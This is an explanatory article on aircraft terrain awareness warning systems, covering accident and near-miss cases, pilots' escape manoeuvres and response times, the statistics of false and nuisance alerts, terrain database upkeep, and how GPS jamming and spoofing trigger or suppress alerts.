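UPS Flight 1354 had the enhanced system, but with old software. The Airbus A300 was approaching Birmingham, Alabama, before dawn on August 14, 2013. The captain changed the descent method without telling the first officer and increased the descent rate to 1,500 feet per minute, according to an NTSB presentation on the accident. The first officer called 1,000 feet but made none of the later height callouts, and the airline had not enabled the automatic low-altitude callouts.

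FlightGlobal reported that a "SINK RATE" alert sounded about eight seconds before the UPS A300 hit the first trees. The captain slowed the descent to 400 feet per minute, according to AIN's *NTSB Points To Unstable Approach in UPS A300 Crash* (2014). At about the same time, the aircraft came out of cloud at around 350 feet, rather than the 1,000 feet the crew had expected. A "TOO LOW TERRAIN" alert sounded one second after the first impact, and the crash killed both pilots.

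At the NTSB hearing, investigator Steve Magladry said the warning system had worked as designed. He added that UPS had not installed a free update, which would have produced the "TOO LOW TERRAIN" call 6.5 seconds earlier, according to AIN's *UPS Addresses Lessons Learned from Birmingham Accident* (2014). The actual call came a second after impact, so with the update the crew would have heard it about 5.5 seconds before impact and about 2.5 seconds after "SINK RATE", when the captain was already starting to correct the descent.

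It is therefore doubtful that the update would have saved them. AIN reported that NTSB member Robert Sumwalt was unsure it would have, given how fast the aircraft was descending. The FAA also left the question open in a later bulletin. UPS said in a statement published by Air Cargo Next that an upgrade would probably have made no difference, although it promised to install one. The airline had an obvious reason to take this view, but the timings support it. The aircraft was descending steeply and crossed the floor late, so even a better floor would have left very little time. The NTSB's recommendations to the FAA addressed both the newer software and the possibility that alerts do not escalate before an aircraft hits the ground.

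### Paris

On May 23, 2022, an Airbus A320 with 178 people on board came within about six feet of the ground while approaching Paris-Charles de Gaulle in heavy rain. The runway's instrument landing system was out of service, so the crew were following a descent path that the aircraft calculated from barometric altitude. A controller had given them a pressure setting of 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001, which put the whole path about 280 feet too low.

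The pilots' checks could not reveal the mistake. The co-pilot compared altitude with distance at every nautical mile, and the numbers matched each time because the wrong setting affected both the planned path and the altitude reading. The BEA found that the aircraft was ready to land, flying at 139 knots and descending at 738 feet per minute. These are almost exactly the conditions in which the five older modes give no warning, and none of them gave one on this approach.

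The first alarm sounded in the control tower, where a separate system warned that the A320 was too low. The aircraft was then 239 feet above the ground and 18 seconds from its lowest point. The controller took nine seconds to pass on the warning and ask whether the crew were okay and could see the runway, but the pilots did not hear him. They had reached what they believed was their minimum altitude without seeing the runway, so they abandoned the landing as the procedure required. The captain pulled the nose up at a radio height of 52 feet, and the aircraft sank to about six feet, nearly a mile short of the runway, before it climbed away. The crew did not know how close they had come to hitting the ground. On the second approach they had the same wrong setting, but they saw the runway from more than 600 feet and corrected their path.

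No TAWS alert sounded on either approach. Automatic height callouts, which come from a different computer, probably sounded on both. The pilots remembered only those at 2,500 and 1,000 feet, but when the BEA had the computers tested, they produced all the programmed calls, including the final "fifty, forty, thirty, twenty". In simulator replays of the approach, qualified pilots also failed to notice or remember some of the callouts, even though the session was meant to check them.

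The warning system was Honeywell's enhanced version, with software from 1998 and position data from the flight management system. Its terrain clearance floor used radio height, so the wrong pressure setting did not affect it. Because the position data was less accurate, the software ended the floor 1.9 nautical miles from the runway to avoid nuisance alerts. The aircraft was already inside that distance when it became low enough that the floor would otherwise have triggered an alert. Only a much larger pressure setting error, of about 23 hectopascals, would have triggered one.

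Honeywell estimated that its software from 2003 onwards, using satellite position, would have called "TOO LOW TERRAIN" at 200 feet, 15 seconds before the lowest point. ACSS, a rival manufacturer, simulated the same approach on its own systems, and all of them gave a premature descent alert more than 20 seconds before the lowest point, followed by "PULL UP" warnings. Both estimates come from manufacturers, though the BEA requested the ACSS simulations and had an FAA representative supervise Honeywell's examination of the unit.

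Between 2004 and 2010, Airbus and Honeywell sent letters encouraging operators to upgrade, but the upgrade was not mandatory and nobody had upgraded this aircraft. By the time of the investigation, upgrading it would have required new hardware and wiring changes as well as new software. The BEA estimated that about 1,600 Airbus and Boeing aircraft still in service had similarly old software, and no rule required their operators to update it. Even the current certification standard does not require new equipment to alert on a normal three-degree descent that is 280 feet too low.

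## What pilots do when the warning sounds

Airlines train pilots in a standard response to terrain warnings, the escape manoeuvre, so that they don't have to improvise one. A US rule, reproduced in *TAWS* (2006), requires the aircraft's flight manual to explain how the crew should react to these warnings.

### The escape manoeuvre

IATA's 2019 guidance describes a typical response to a warning. The crew push the throttles to maximum thrust, and the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and raises the nose "smoothly but aggressively" until the aircraft is close to a stall. Pilots can judge that limit by the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column shortly before a stall, or by pitch limit marks on a display. They keep climbing until the warning stops and they are sure the aircraft is safe, then tell air traffic control.

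The guidance recommends climbing without turning, because a banked wing uses some of its lift to turn, leaving less for the climb. Pilots may turn as they climb if they can see outside or have good reason to think that turning is safer. They must not use the terrain display to steer between hills.

At night or in cloud, IATA wants crews to apply the procedure immediately, even for a caution, without delaying to diagnose the alert. In daylight or clear air, they may instead take "positive corrective action" until the alert stops or the flight path is safe. A clear night fits both descriptions, and the guidance does not specify which rule applies.

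The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) distinguishes by type of alert instead. Its recommended procedure, given in Business Aviation Insider's *NBAA Safety Committee Works to Reduce Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents*, is for the crew to evaluate the situation and adjust the flight path after a caution. After a warning, they should act at once and, if they are on approach, abandon the landing. *Response to a "PULL UP" Warning*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, is stricter about the pilot's state of mind. It calls for a "rapid and instinctive" response and says pilots should not stop to ask why the warning sounded or assume that it is false.

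### How much choice the pilot has left

Pilots formally have the same authority as the pilots of TWA Flight 514 had. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, an IATA presentation to airlines (Yeates, 2025), still calls pilots "the final authority" and adds that they remain responsible for knowing their surroundings even with the warning system.

Manufacturers and airlines worked out the response to a terrain warning in advance, when they had time to think, and pilots have practised it in a simulator. When the warning sounds, the pilot has little left to decide except whether to follow the procedure.

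There is a good argument for limiting discretion in this way, because in CFIT the crew is usually wrong about where they are. If they check the warning against their own idea of their position, they use up seconds relying on the likely source of the error. An unnecessary climb usually takes some fuel and a few minutes, while ignoring a warning can kill everyone on board. Following the rule can therefore be sensible even if most warnings turn out to be unnecessary, and it gives pilots effective control although it leaves them less choice.

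The argument is weaker when pilots can see the terrain and have reliable information of their own, which is why IATA's daylight rule is looser. The argument also depends on the aircraft being able to climb safely, which some aircraft cannot do in some weather.

Airlines can check whether crews comply. In its guidance, IATA asks pilots to file a written report whenever they change the flight path because of an alert. It also recommends that airlines set their flight data software to flag every alert, so they can find out about an ignored warning even if nobody reports it. The airline may then retrain or discipline the crew.

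Pilots have final authority, but they can also be prosecuted for ignoring a warning. In March 2007, the captain of a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 continued a much too fast approach to Yogyakarta despite repeated ground proximity alerts and the co-pilot's calls to abandon the landing. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and 21 people died, though the accident was not CFIT. An Indonesian court sentenced the captain to two years in prison for negligence in 2009, but a higher court overturned the conviction later that year.

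### How quickly pilots respond

The largest set of evidence comes from Honeywell's equipment, which stores data from 20 seconds before each caution or warning to 10 seconds after it. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reported that Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell had analyzed records from more than 18 million flights. IATA published some of the results without verifying them, and said the flights took place between 1997 and mid-2012.

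The records contained few measurements of what the pilot did, so Ishihara counted a response when the aircraft's nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees after the alert. By this measure, the most common response time was two seconds, and it varied little between cautions and warnings or between types of alert. Pilots also responded to similar proportions of "terrain, terrain", "too low, terrain" and "terrain, pull up" alerts. This surprised Ishihara, who had expected them to respond faster and much more often to "pull up".

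Two seconds is quick, but the response times leave out crews who ignored the warning and crews who took more than ten seconds to respond, which is longer than the recording covers. The figures therefore cannot show how long a typical pilot takes. They also come from far fewer events than 18 million flights might suggest. In IATA's charts of response times, the tallest bar represents no more than 400 responses.

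The definition of a response is also generous. At 150 knots, tilting the flight path up by 1.4 degrees reduces the descent rate by only about 370 feet per minute. A pilot descending at 2,000 feet per minute who made only that change would still be descending at more than 1,600 feet per minute, yet would count as having responded. Some responses may not be reactions to the alert, because two-thirds of the alerts for excessive descent rate came below 200 feet, and pilots raise the nose shortly before every touchdown.

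Failures to respond are just as hard to interpret, because the records do not include the date, time or weather. Ishihara pointed out that many alerts may have sounded in clear daylight, when procedures did not require a response.

Crews often have little idea that a warning is coming. In 65 percent of the terrain awareness alerts, neither pilot had selected the terrain display beforehand, so the crew had no picture of the terrain on their screens to compare with the alert. Both pilots had selected it in only 2 percent. The share of all flights with the display off may be lower than 65 percent, because crews who were watching it may have avoided the terrain before any alert sounded.

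Surprise may slow pilots' response. In 1981 the NTSB described a "delayed response syndrome" with the first-generation system. Most terrain warnings sounded while the aircraft was under radar control, and the NTSB thought that pilots would then need some time to recover from the shock. One of the accident crews it cited was under radar control, and another was trying to follow a controller's clearance into a holding pattern. Pilots who doubt that the warning is genuine can take even longer to respond, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority warned in FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*.

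### What the delay costs

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, or 33 feet per second, when the warning sounds. It keeps descending at that rate until the pilot reacts. The pilot then pulls up with an extra half a g, so everyone on board feels one and a half times their normal weight. This slows the descent by about 16 feet per second every second, so the aircraft stops descending after 2.1 seconds, during which it loses another 35 feet.

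Over rising ground, the aircraft also has to climb as steeply as the slope before it stops getting closer. The last column of the table assumes a speed of 150 knots and ground that rises one foot for every ten feet of distance:

| Reaction time (seconds) | Height lost before the pull-up (feet) | Total height lost before the climb begins (feet) | Total clearance lost over rising ground (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
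| 2 | 67 | 101 | 224 |
| 5 | 167 | 201 | 400 |
| 10 | 333 | 368 | 693 |

Even if the pilot reacts in two seconds, two-thirds of the total height loss occurs before the pilot does anything. With a ten-second reaction, the share is nine-tenths. Pulling half as hard would lose another 35 feet, about as much as reacting one second later. This supports the rule against diagnosing the warning first, since the aircraft loses more height if the pilot spends a few seconds working out whether the warning is genuine than if the pilot pulls up rather gently. The real losses would be somewhat larger, because the aircraft takes a moment to build up the extra half a g.

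### How often pilots fail to respond

Richard Meikle, who leads NBAA's working group on CFIT, told NBAA (2026) that response rates to warnings in the industry data his group had reviewed were "generally quite poor". He said the rates did not seem to depend on whether crews were in cloud or clear air, flying by night or day, or over mountains or flat land. Pilots may not realise how quickly they lose height, and Meikle said there were signs that crews believe they have more time than they do or doubt that the warnings are legitimate.

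That last remark counts against the charitable reading of Honeywell's records, that pilots ignored alerts mainly when they could see the ground. If that were so, they should respond much more often at night and in cloud. But NBAA gave no figures and did not say how it defined a response, so it is hard to know how poor the rates are. NBAA has been surveying pilots to find out why they do not respond in time. In the May/June 2026 issue of Business Aviation Insider, it was still inviting pilots to take part, and it does not appear to have published any results since.

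Accident reports give more detail about a much smaller number of cases. IATA's *CFIT* (2016) covers 2005 to 2014, when the association counted 67 CFIT accidents. Only nine had English-language reports detailed enough to analyse:

| Accident | Terrain alert | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Unknown | Unknown |
| May 2005 | Probably a brief alert 25 seconds before impact, then "pull up" for the last 5 seconds | No effective correction |
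| May 2006 | Warnings before impact | Both pilots moved the controls, in opposite directions |
| August 2008 | Numerous alerts and warnings | Ignored them |
| May 2010 | "Too low terrain" at 280 feet, then many more | Started to climb, then pushed the nose down |
| July 2010 | 21 warnings | Confused inputs, with only a brief climb |
| August 2011 | "Sink rate" 4 seconds before impact | Abandoned the landing 2 seconds before impact |
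| April 2013 | None | Not applicable |
| August 2013 | "Sink rate" about 8 seconds before the first trees | Slowed the descent |

By this count, four of the nine crews, those in the accidents of May 2006, August 2008, May 2010 and July 2010, received warnings and responded badly or not at all. In most of the others, the alert was late, absent or unknown. IATA considers nine accidents too few for meaningful statistics.

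Pilots are often said to have responded inadequately in 47 percent of 51 accidents and incidents. That more precise figure does not come from this study and is usually attributed to a later IATA report covering 2008 to 2017. Even if it is correct, it does not measure how often pilots ignore warnings. Crews who respond well mostly avoid the accident, so a sample made up largely of accidents overrepresents poor responses.

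The nine cases are more useful for showing how responses fail. Only the crew in August 2008 simply carried on. In May 2010, an airliner was approaching Tripoli when "too low terrain" sounded, and the captain correctly ordered the co-pilot to abandon the landing. Investigators concluded that the aircraft's rapid acceleration then created an illusion. A pilot who can't see outside can mistake acceleration for a steep climb. Both pilots made large control inputs, and the captain held the nose down through repeated warnings until the aircraft hit the ground. An escape manoeuvre at full thrust can produce the same sensation, so pilots need to trust their instruments during it.

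The July 2010 accident near Islamabad killed 152 people. When the first terrain alert sounded, the first officer told the captain to turn left. The captain turned the heading knob but had not switched the autopilot to the mode that used it, so the aircraft did not respond. When he selected that mode, the aircraft turned right, towards higher ground. In the last 70 seconds, the crew heard 15 "pull up" warnings. The first officer also urged the captain to pull up but did not take over.

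The first officer had the knowledge but lacked the captain's authority. IATA noted that the captain had intimidated the first officer from the start of the flight, and that in several accidents the first officer recognised the danger when the captain apparently did not. It recommended that airlines give the junior pilot clear emergency authority to take control. Without that authority, a first officer who hears a warning may not feel able to act on it.

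### Mount Salak and Smolensk

On May 9, 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 was giving a demonstration flight for potential customers near Jakarta. It was in cloud when its terrain system warned of high ground ahead. The captain assumed the terrain database was wrong and switched off the terrain warnings. The aircraft hit Mount Salak 38 seconds after the warning, and all 45 people on board died.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee tested the flight in a simulator and found that a recovery would probably have worked up to 24 seconds after the first warning. The crew had far more time than the ten seconds in the last row of the height-loss table. The captain diagnosed the warning wrongly and used his authority to silence it. The procedure forbids pilots from reasoning about the warning in this way, but it works only if they follow it.

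A Polish Air Force Tupolev Tu-154M crashed in thick fog while approaching Smolensk, Russia, on April 10, 2010. All 96 people on board died, including Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński. The plane's terrain system was on and gave repeated warnings. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which led the Russian investigation, listed among the immediate causes that the crew did not respond to the warnings and descended far below the minimum altitude without seeing the ground.

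Smolensk's airport was not in the system's database, so the system could not recognise a landing there and was likely to give warnings even on a correct approach. That gave the crew a reason to discount the warnings, but also left them unable to tell a genuine warning from a nuisance one, and in fog they had no other way to check in time.

### A climb into cloud

Following a warning can also be dangerous. On October 22, 2013, an air ambulance helicopter with three people on board was flying before dawn to collect a patient in Tennessee. The operator had turned down two calls that night because of the weather. The helicopter had a terrain and obstacle warning system but was not equipped to fly by instruments in cloud.

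*HTAWS Technology* (2015), an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the NTSB's account of a helicopter crash that killed everyone on board. An unlit mobile phone tower 140 feet tall and a water tower 115 feet tall stood near the helicopter's track. At the last data point, the helicopter was about 1,116 feet above the ground, climbing and turning away from its course. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had probably climbed into cloud and lost control.

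No recording of the warning system survived. The NTSB inferred from research and test flights that the pilot "may have received" an obstacle alert that prompted the climb. It was more definite in its statement of probable cause, where it wrote that he flew into cloud "while responding to an obstacle alert". The evidence described better supports the more cautious wording.

If the inference is right, the pilot responded roughly as aeroplane pilots learn to, but his aircraft was not equipped to fly in the cloud above it. By the last data point, he was nearly 1,000 feet above the top of either tower. The alert could warn him of the obstacle, but a safe response also depended on the cloud, which the system did not measure.

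### Canberra

On the evening of October 2, 2025, a pilot was flying a Cirrus SR22T, a single-engine private aircraft, to Canberra with one passenger. Australian Flying's *Private pilot experienced high workload before ground proximity alert on approach* (2026) summarises the official investigation. The pilot mistook an arrival clearance for an instruction to descend immediately and went below the 9,000-foot minimum. A controller told him to climb back. He then missed a turn while reprogramming the navigation system for an approach he had not expected.

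The controller directed the aircraft towards another runway and cleared it for a visual approach. Night procedures had come into force a few minutes earlier, but the controller did not know this and did not tell the pilot to hold altitude until he was established on the approach guidance lights beside the runway. The pilot did not use those lights and descended too low. He could see the runway lights and the horizon, but not the ground below. The "terrain, pull up" warning sounded, and the aircraft levelled off about 500 feet above the ground, returned to the correct descent path and landed safely.

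The Cirrus case closely resembles that of TWA Flight 514. In both, the pilot misunderstood a clearance and the controller left out an altitude instruction that might have helped. But the Cirrus pilot still had room to act when he received a warning about terrain he could not see.

The pilot levelled off and continued to the runway instead of flying the full escape manoeuvre. IATA's night-flying guidance for airlines would have called for a maximum climb, but it does not bind private pilots, and its wording about clear nights is ambiguous. Levelling off worked here, but it would have left less margin if the ground ahead had been rising.

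Recoveries like this get much less attention than crashes. HindSight (2015), an aviation safety magazine, lists another from May 2013, when an ATR 72 approaching Moranbah, Australia, began descending rapidly near the ground while its pilots were trying to avoid cloud. They heard several warnings and recovered, and nobody was hurt. IATA recommended studying near misses to learn what had stopped them from becoming accidents. Measuring how often pilots respond well would require a count of these recoveries as well as accident reports.

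## False and unwanted warnings

The captain of the Sukhoi Superjet that hit Mount Salak switched off his terrain warnings because he thought the database was wrong. He was mistaken, but he had some reason to suspect it, since most terrain alerts are unwanted and bad data cause most of the unwanted ones. Unwanted alerts include nuisance alerts and false alerts. False alerts come from a fault or from wrong data.

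### Why most alerts are unwanted

Very few flights come close to hitting terrain. Even a system that hardly ever alerts on a safe flight can therefore produce more unwanted alerts than genuine ones, because there are so many more safe flights. Let p be the share of flights that get into real danger from terrain, s the probability that the system alerts on one of those flights, and a the probability that it alerts on a safe flight. Then:

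Share of alerts that are genuine = ps / (ps + (1 − p)a)

According to FlightGlobal, the UK Civil Aviation Authority found in the mid-2000s that UK crews could expect about 26 terrain alerts per million flights, with seven false alerts for every genuine one. That is about 3.25 genuine alerts (ps) and 22.75 unwanted ones ((1 − p)a) per million flights. Seven-eighths of the alerts were unwanted even though the system gave no alert on 99.998 percent of safe flights.

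The same formula gives the effect of changing either rate:

| Case | Genuine alerts per million flights | Unwanted alerts per million flights | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK figures | 3.25 | 22.75 | 1 in 8 |
| Half as many unwanted alerts | 3.25 | 11.4 | 1 in 4.5 |
| Half as many flights in danger | 1.6 | 22.75 | 1 in 15 |
| Unwanted alerts cut by 86 percent | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1 in 2 |

The third row means that if better training and terrain displays keep more crews out of danger, a smaller share of alerts will be genuine. The alerts will then look worse even though the equipment works as well as before.

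An alert that is right one time in eight is still very informative. If the system catches nearly all real dangers, the chance that a given flight is in danger is about three in a million before the alert and one in eight after it, so a pilot who knew these odds would climb at every alert.

### How seldom a pilot hears one

A pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career can expect about 0.4 alerts at the UK rate. If alerts are spread evenly, two pilots in three will never hear one outside a simulator, and only about one in 20 will hear a genuine one. Honeywell's analysis, also reported by FlightGlobal, gave a rate of up to 60 warnings per million departures, or about 0.9 per career. The analysis covered 500,000 flights in 2005, so that rate is based on about 30 warnings.

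Pilots probably trust the warnings more when unwanted ones are rare. IATA notes that frequent false and nuisance warnings from the first-generation system made pilots distrust it. A pilot who has never heard an unwanted alert has had no chance to develop a habit of ignoring them. But Bateman told FlightGlobal that even one false alert was too many, because it hurt the warning's credibility.

Because alerts are rare, pilots get little practice responding to them in flight. This is Bainbridge's problem of the operator who must suddenly do something they rarely do, and airlines address it by having pilots rehearse the escape manoeuvre in simulators. A simulator can teach the movements, but it reproduces the surprise less well because pilots in training expect something to go wrong. Even so, rare alerts with regular rehearsal seem better than frequent unwanted alerts, which would mainly give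 pilots practice in dismissing them.

Unwanted alerts also cluster, which the averages don't show. If a runway is missing from the database, every crew that lands there may get an alert, and crews who fly there each week will soon learn to disregard it. Some airlines tell their crews to dismiss alerts in certain circumstances, according to IATA's *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, a risk assessment completed in August 2022.

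### What causes the alerts

The Honeywell records that IATA published also show what set off the forward-looking alerts and the clearance floors around runways:

| Cause | Share of alerts (percent) |
|---|---|
| Runway not in the database | 44 |
| Map shift in the flight management system | 13 |
| Manoeuvring close to terrain in visual flight | 12 |
| Altimeter set to read zero on the runway, without geometric altitude | 9 |
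| Terrain data too coarse | 7 |
| Error in the terrain database | 5 |
| Satellite positioning anomaly | 3 |
| Error in the runway database | 3 |
| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2 |
| Altimeter error | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

If a runway is missing from the database, as at Smolensk, the system cannot recognise a normal landing there. According to IATA, runways were often missing because the airline had not installed the latest database.

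Map shift occurs when the flight management system calculates the wrong position, so the terrain computer checks the wrong part of the map. The altimeter problem arises in countries where pilots set the altimeter to read zero on the runway. At an airport 600 feet above sea level, the altimeter then reads 600 feet less than the aircraft's altitude. A computer that compares this reading with the map will place the aircraft 600 feet too low.

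Missing, wrong or coarse data caused 59 percent of these alerts in total. This is close to Bateman's earlier estimate that database errors caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings.

Only 2 percent of the alerts came from a premature descent or from flight towards terrain or an obstacle, whereas the UK regulator found that one in eight alerts was genuine. The two counts probably include different things. Honeywell's units recorded cautions as well as warnings, on aircraft all over the world, many of them with old databases. Some alerts during visual manoeuvring may also have been useful to the crew, even though they could see the ground.

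The older modes had different problems. Faults outside the warning computer, mainly in the radio altimeter, caused 57 percent of Mode 4 alerts, which warn that the aircraft is too low for its gear and flap settings. Most Mode 3 alerts, for losing height after takeoff, came from aircraft flying circuits of an airport, for example in training. A third of glideslope alerts sounded below 100 feet, where many pilots deliberately flew below the beam.

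### Recorders, anonymity and software

Honeywell could compile these figures because it had built recorders into its units in 1995. Pilots' own reports would have given a much less complete record. Bateman (2015) wrote in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* that many pilots still hesitated to report a close call with terrain unless a controller, a passenger or their airline raised it.

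Pilots and airlines had reason to fear a device that recorded their mistakes. In 1995, the first airlines to install the system and their pilots' associations agreed with Honeywell that the recordings would omit the date, time and aircraft registration. The recordings include the aircraft's position, speed, height, gear and flap settings, and the software and database versions. An airline can download them to a memory card, study them and choose whether to pass them on. Bateman reported that by 2008 Honeywell had audited more than 11 million departures, out of about 300 million by large Western-built jets.

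Anonymity makes pilots' responses harder to interpret, but the software version matters more than the date for finding out why alerts sounded. Bateman criticised a study by the FAA and the industry for using airlines' ordinary flight data, which did not show who had made the warning unit, how old its software and database were, or whether it had a direct satellite connection. Without those details, researchers could not tell whether an alert was caused by a design fault or by an airline's failure to update the unit.

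Honeywell used the recordings to check runway positions and revise its software. According to FlightGlobal, one free upgrade reduced false alerts from noisy satellite data and extended the protective floor closer to the runway, from one nautical mile away to a quarter of a mile. Better data and software can reduce unwanted alerts without delaying genuine ones, because a computer with an accurate map and position can tell landings from mistakes that used to look the same.

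Bateman put the rate of unwanted alerts at less than one per 20,000 flights on the best-equipped aircraft, which had current software, a current database, and satellite position and altitude sent directly to the warning unit. That limit equals 50 per million flights, about twice the UK regulator's figure for unwanted alerts on all aircraft, so he and the regulator probably counted different kinds of alert. Bateman attributed most of the remaining alerts on the best-equipped aircraft to unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft has not settled at the right speed and descent rate. IATA reported that 98 percent of Mode 2 alerts, which warn of closing too fast with the ground, came from aircraft with older software or without satellite position or geometric altitude. This is further evidence that upgrades helped, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many flights those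 aircraft made.

### Who maintains the data

Warnings from first-generation equipment depended mainly on instruments aboard the aircraft. Later equipment uses a terrain database, so the pilot's effective control also depends on the people who keep that database current. A government has to publish changes to runways and obstacles, the manufacturer has to add them to the database, and the airline has to load the updated version.

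In its 2022 assessment, IATA found delays at each of these steps. Governments sometimes published changes late or left out runway details, and often did not announce that an obstacle was gone. One large European airline typically needed a month to update all its aircraft of a single type, while a smaller one aimed to do it in a week. Newer aircraft such as the Boeing 787 can receive the data wirelessly, but on older types an engineer has to update a memory card on the flight deck.

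Honeywell releases a new database every 56 days. If a runway opens just after one release, and the airline takes a month to load the next one, the aircraft may fly for nearly three months without that runway in its database. During that time the crew may get false alerts there. Old data can also omit a real danger, such as a new tower. The pilot can do little about this in flight, and the airline usually has to use the database supplier that the equipment manufacturer assigns. At the time of the assessment, IATA's audit standards recommended that airlines keep the data current but did not require it.

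### Jamming and spoofing

Since 2023, false position signals have become a major source of unwanted alerts. Spoofing replaces satellite signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver may report a wrong position, altitude or time as if it were correct. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Armed forces do most of the spoofing and jamming in or near conflict zones, and airliners are rarely the target.

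A counterfeit GPS signal can cause a false terrain alert by giving the warning system the wrong position or height. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), a study by 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, emphasises errors in height. The enhanced system can use inertial sensors as a backup for horizontal position, but it uses satellite altitude to calculate geometric altitude. It may also keep some corrupted values after the receiver recovers, so a crew can hear "PULL UP" hours later, on approach to an airport far from the interference.

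The same error can prevent a genuine alert. Suppose an aircraft at 5,000 feet is heading for a 6,000-foot ridge, but a counterfeit signal places it over the sea. The map elevation there is zero, so the computer calculates 5,000 feet of clearance and gives no forward-looking alert. The radio altimeter modes still work because they do not use satellite signals, but they have the same gaps as the first-generation system.

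The direct satellite connection that remedied map shift and altimeter errors also lets false data into the terrain system. OPSGROUP found that many pilots believed they could protect the system by deselecting satellite data in the flight management system. This does not work, because the terrain computer has its own satellite feed.

### How often interference occurs

OPSGROUP reported that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and 1,500 a day by that summer. In 2026, a CNN story carried by KION cited an estimate by Benoit Figuet of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences that GPS interference affected about 900 flights a day. Boeing has more direct measurements. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, describes software on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s that detected symptoms of interference on 90,532 of 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025,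 or about 30 percent. Most of the affected flights lost the signal, and 19 percent of them had position errors. These are long-haul aircraft, so the rate may not hold for airliners in general. Ankara's airspace had the highest rate, at 77 percent, and in late November 2026 it was still first on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s weekly list of affected regions.

Fewer figures are available for terrain alerts. OPSGROUP found that one air traffic control centre received 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024. The centre classed 595 of these as spoofing, and it received 36 reports of terrain system activations and eight of uncoordinated climbs. If all 36 activations were among the 595 spoofing reports, about 6 percent of those reports involved a terrain alert.

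At that rate, and using the UK figure for genuine alerts, only about one in 19,000 alerts on spoofed flights would be genuine. This estimate is very rough, because crews are more likely to report spoofing when it sets off an alarm, and crews who have lost their navigation are probably in more danger than usual. But even if it is wrong by a factor of 100, nearly all the alerts would still be false.

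Obeying a false alert in these conditions can be dangerous as well as waste fuel and time. At cruising altitude, an aircraft has little spare thrust, and OPSGROUP received reports of speed falling rapidly towards a stall when crews pulled up. People who are not wearing seat belts may get hurt. A sudden climb may also take the aircraft towards other traffic, and the "PULL UP" alert takes priority over alerts about other aircraft, as EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) points out.

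### When pilots stop believing the alerts

OPSGROUP's final report, *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), warned that crews were getting used to ignoring terrain warnings they had once always followed, and said that reactions were delayed and trust had already eroded. Its evidence was mostly reports and a survey of nearly 2,000 crew members, 70 percent of whom rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme. Worried pilots may have been more likely to answer, and the survey did not measure how quickly anyone responded to an alert.

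An earlier experiment led from the University of Oxford, *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), observed how pilots respond to repeated false alerts. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulated approach to Birmingham, England, and each heard a false "Terrain, terrain, pull up" at about 500 feet. Twenty abandoned the landing, and they generally described the choice as automatic. The other ten landed. Pilots may disregard such an alert close to the airport if they are certain of their position.

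On their second approach, the 20 pilots who had climbed away heard another false alert, which started 250 feet higher than the first. Eleven switched the system off, eight landed with it on, and one abandoned the landing again. In all, 12 of the 30 pilots switched the system off, and none of those 12 would have trusted it later in the flight. Twenty-nine of the 30 felt at least some distrust.

Most of the pilots who faced a repeated alert switched the system off, though they were a minority of the whole group. The experiment was limited because the simulator ran on gaming computers, the experimenter acted as a co-pilot who gave no advice on decisions, and the pilots knew they were in a study of cyber attacks. They may have been quicker to suspect a false alert than a crew on an ordinary flight, although 27 said they would have done the same in a real aircraft.

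The pilots' behaviour was reasonable in one respect, because by the second approach they had seen the first alert prove false in the same place and were sure of their position. They used their authority over the system to stop a distraction, but switching it off also removed its protection against any later mistake. If they had later lost track of the terrain, they would have had less effective control.

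### What regulators and manufacturers advise

According to an FAA presentation on interference, pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures, but when spoofing causes repeated terrain alerts, they must either ignore the alerts or keep flying mandatory evasive manoeuvres. They cannot mute the voice alerts or lower their volume.

OPSGROUP recommends treating the two generations of alert differently. It advises crews to follow every alert from the radio altimeter modes without delay, since spoofing does not affect them, and to agree before the approach how they will respond to forward-looking alerts. If the airline's procedures allow, crews can switch off the forward-looking function at cruising altitude and leave the older modes working. This advice is sensible, but it requires a startled crew to identify the type of alert before acting, which the standard procedure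 tries to avoid.

Some crews also reset the terrain computer in flight by pulling its circuit breaker, often without official approval. OPSGROUP received anecdotal reports that this stopped later false alerts.

EASA's advice, updated in July 2026, recommends that airlines train crews to recognise interference, check position by means other than satellites where possible, and follow the manufacturer's instructions for each aircraft type. The advice is not mandatory, because EASA does not currently class the problem as an unsafe condition that would justify binding orders. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), published by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says that a pilot who has received a false warning may be tempted to disregard a similar real one, and asks crews to prepare for missing warnings as well as false ones. It also asks pilots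 to record any interference in the aircraft's technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground, since the effects can last into the next flight.

Better equipment is coming slowly. Honeywell's *Addressing the jamming and spoofing challenge* describes a planned upgrade that would reject spoofed signals and let the forward-looking function use other sources of position. Carey (2025) reported in *GPS Jamming, Spoofing Fixes Still ‘Years Away’* that Honeywell would improve one of its main terrain units in 2026, but that better satellite receivers would take years. In August 2026, Murphy still listed Boeing's updates to the terrain system as in progress.

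### An air ambulance crash in New Mexico

Shortly after midnight on May 14, 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and two flight nurses died. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* reports that it was apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor.

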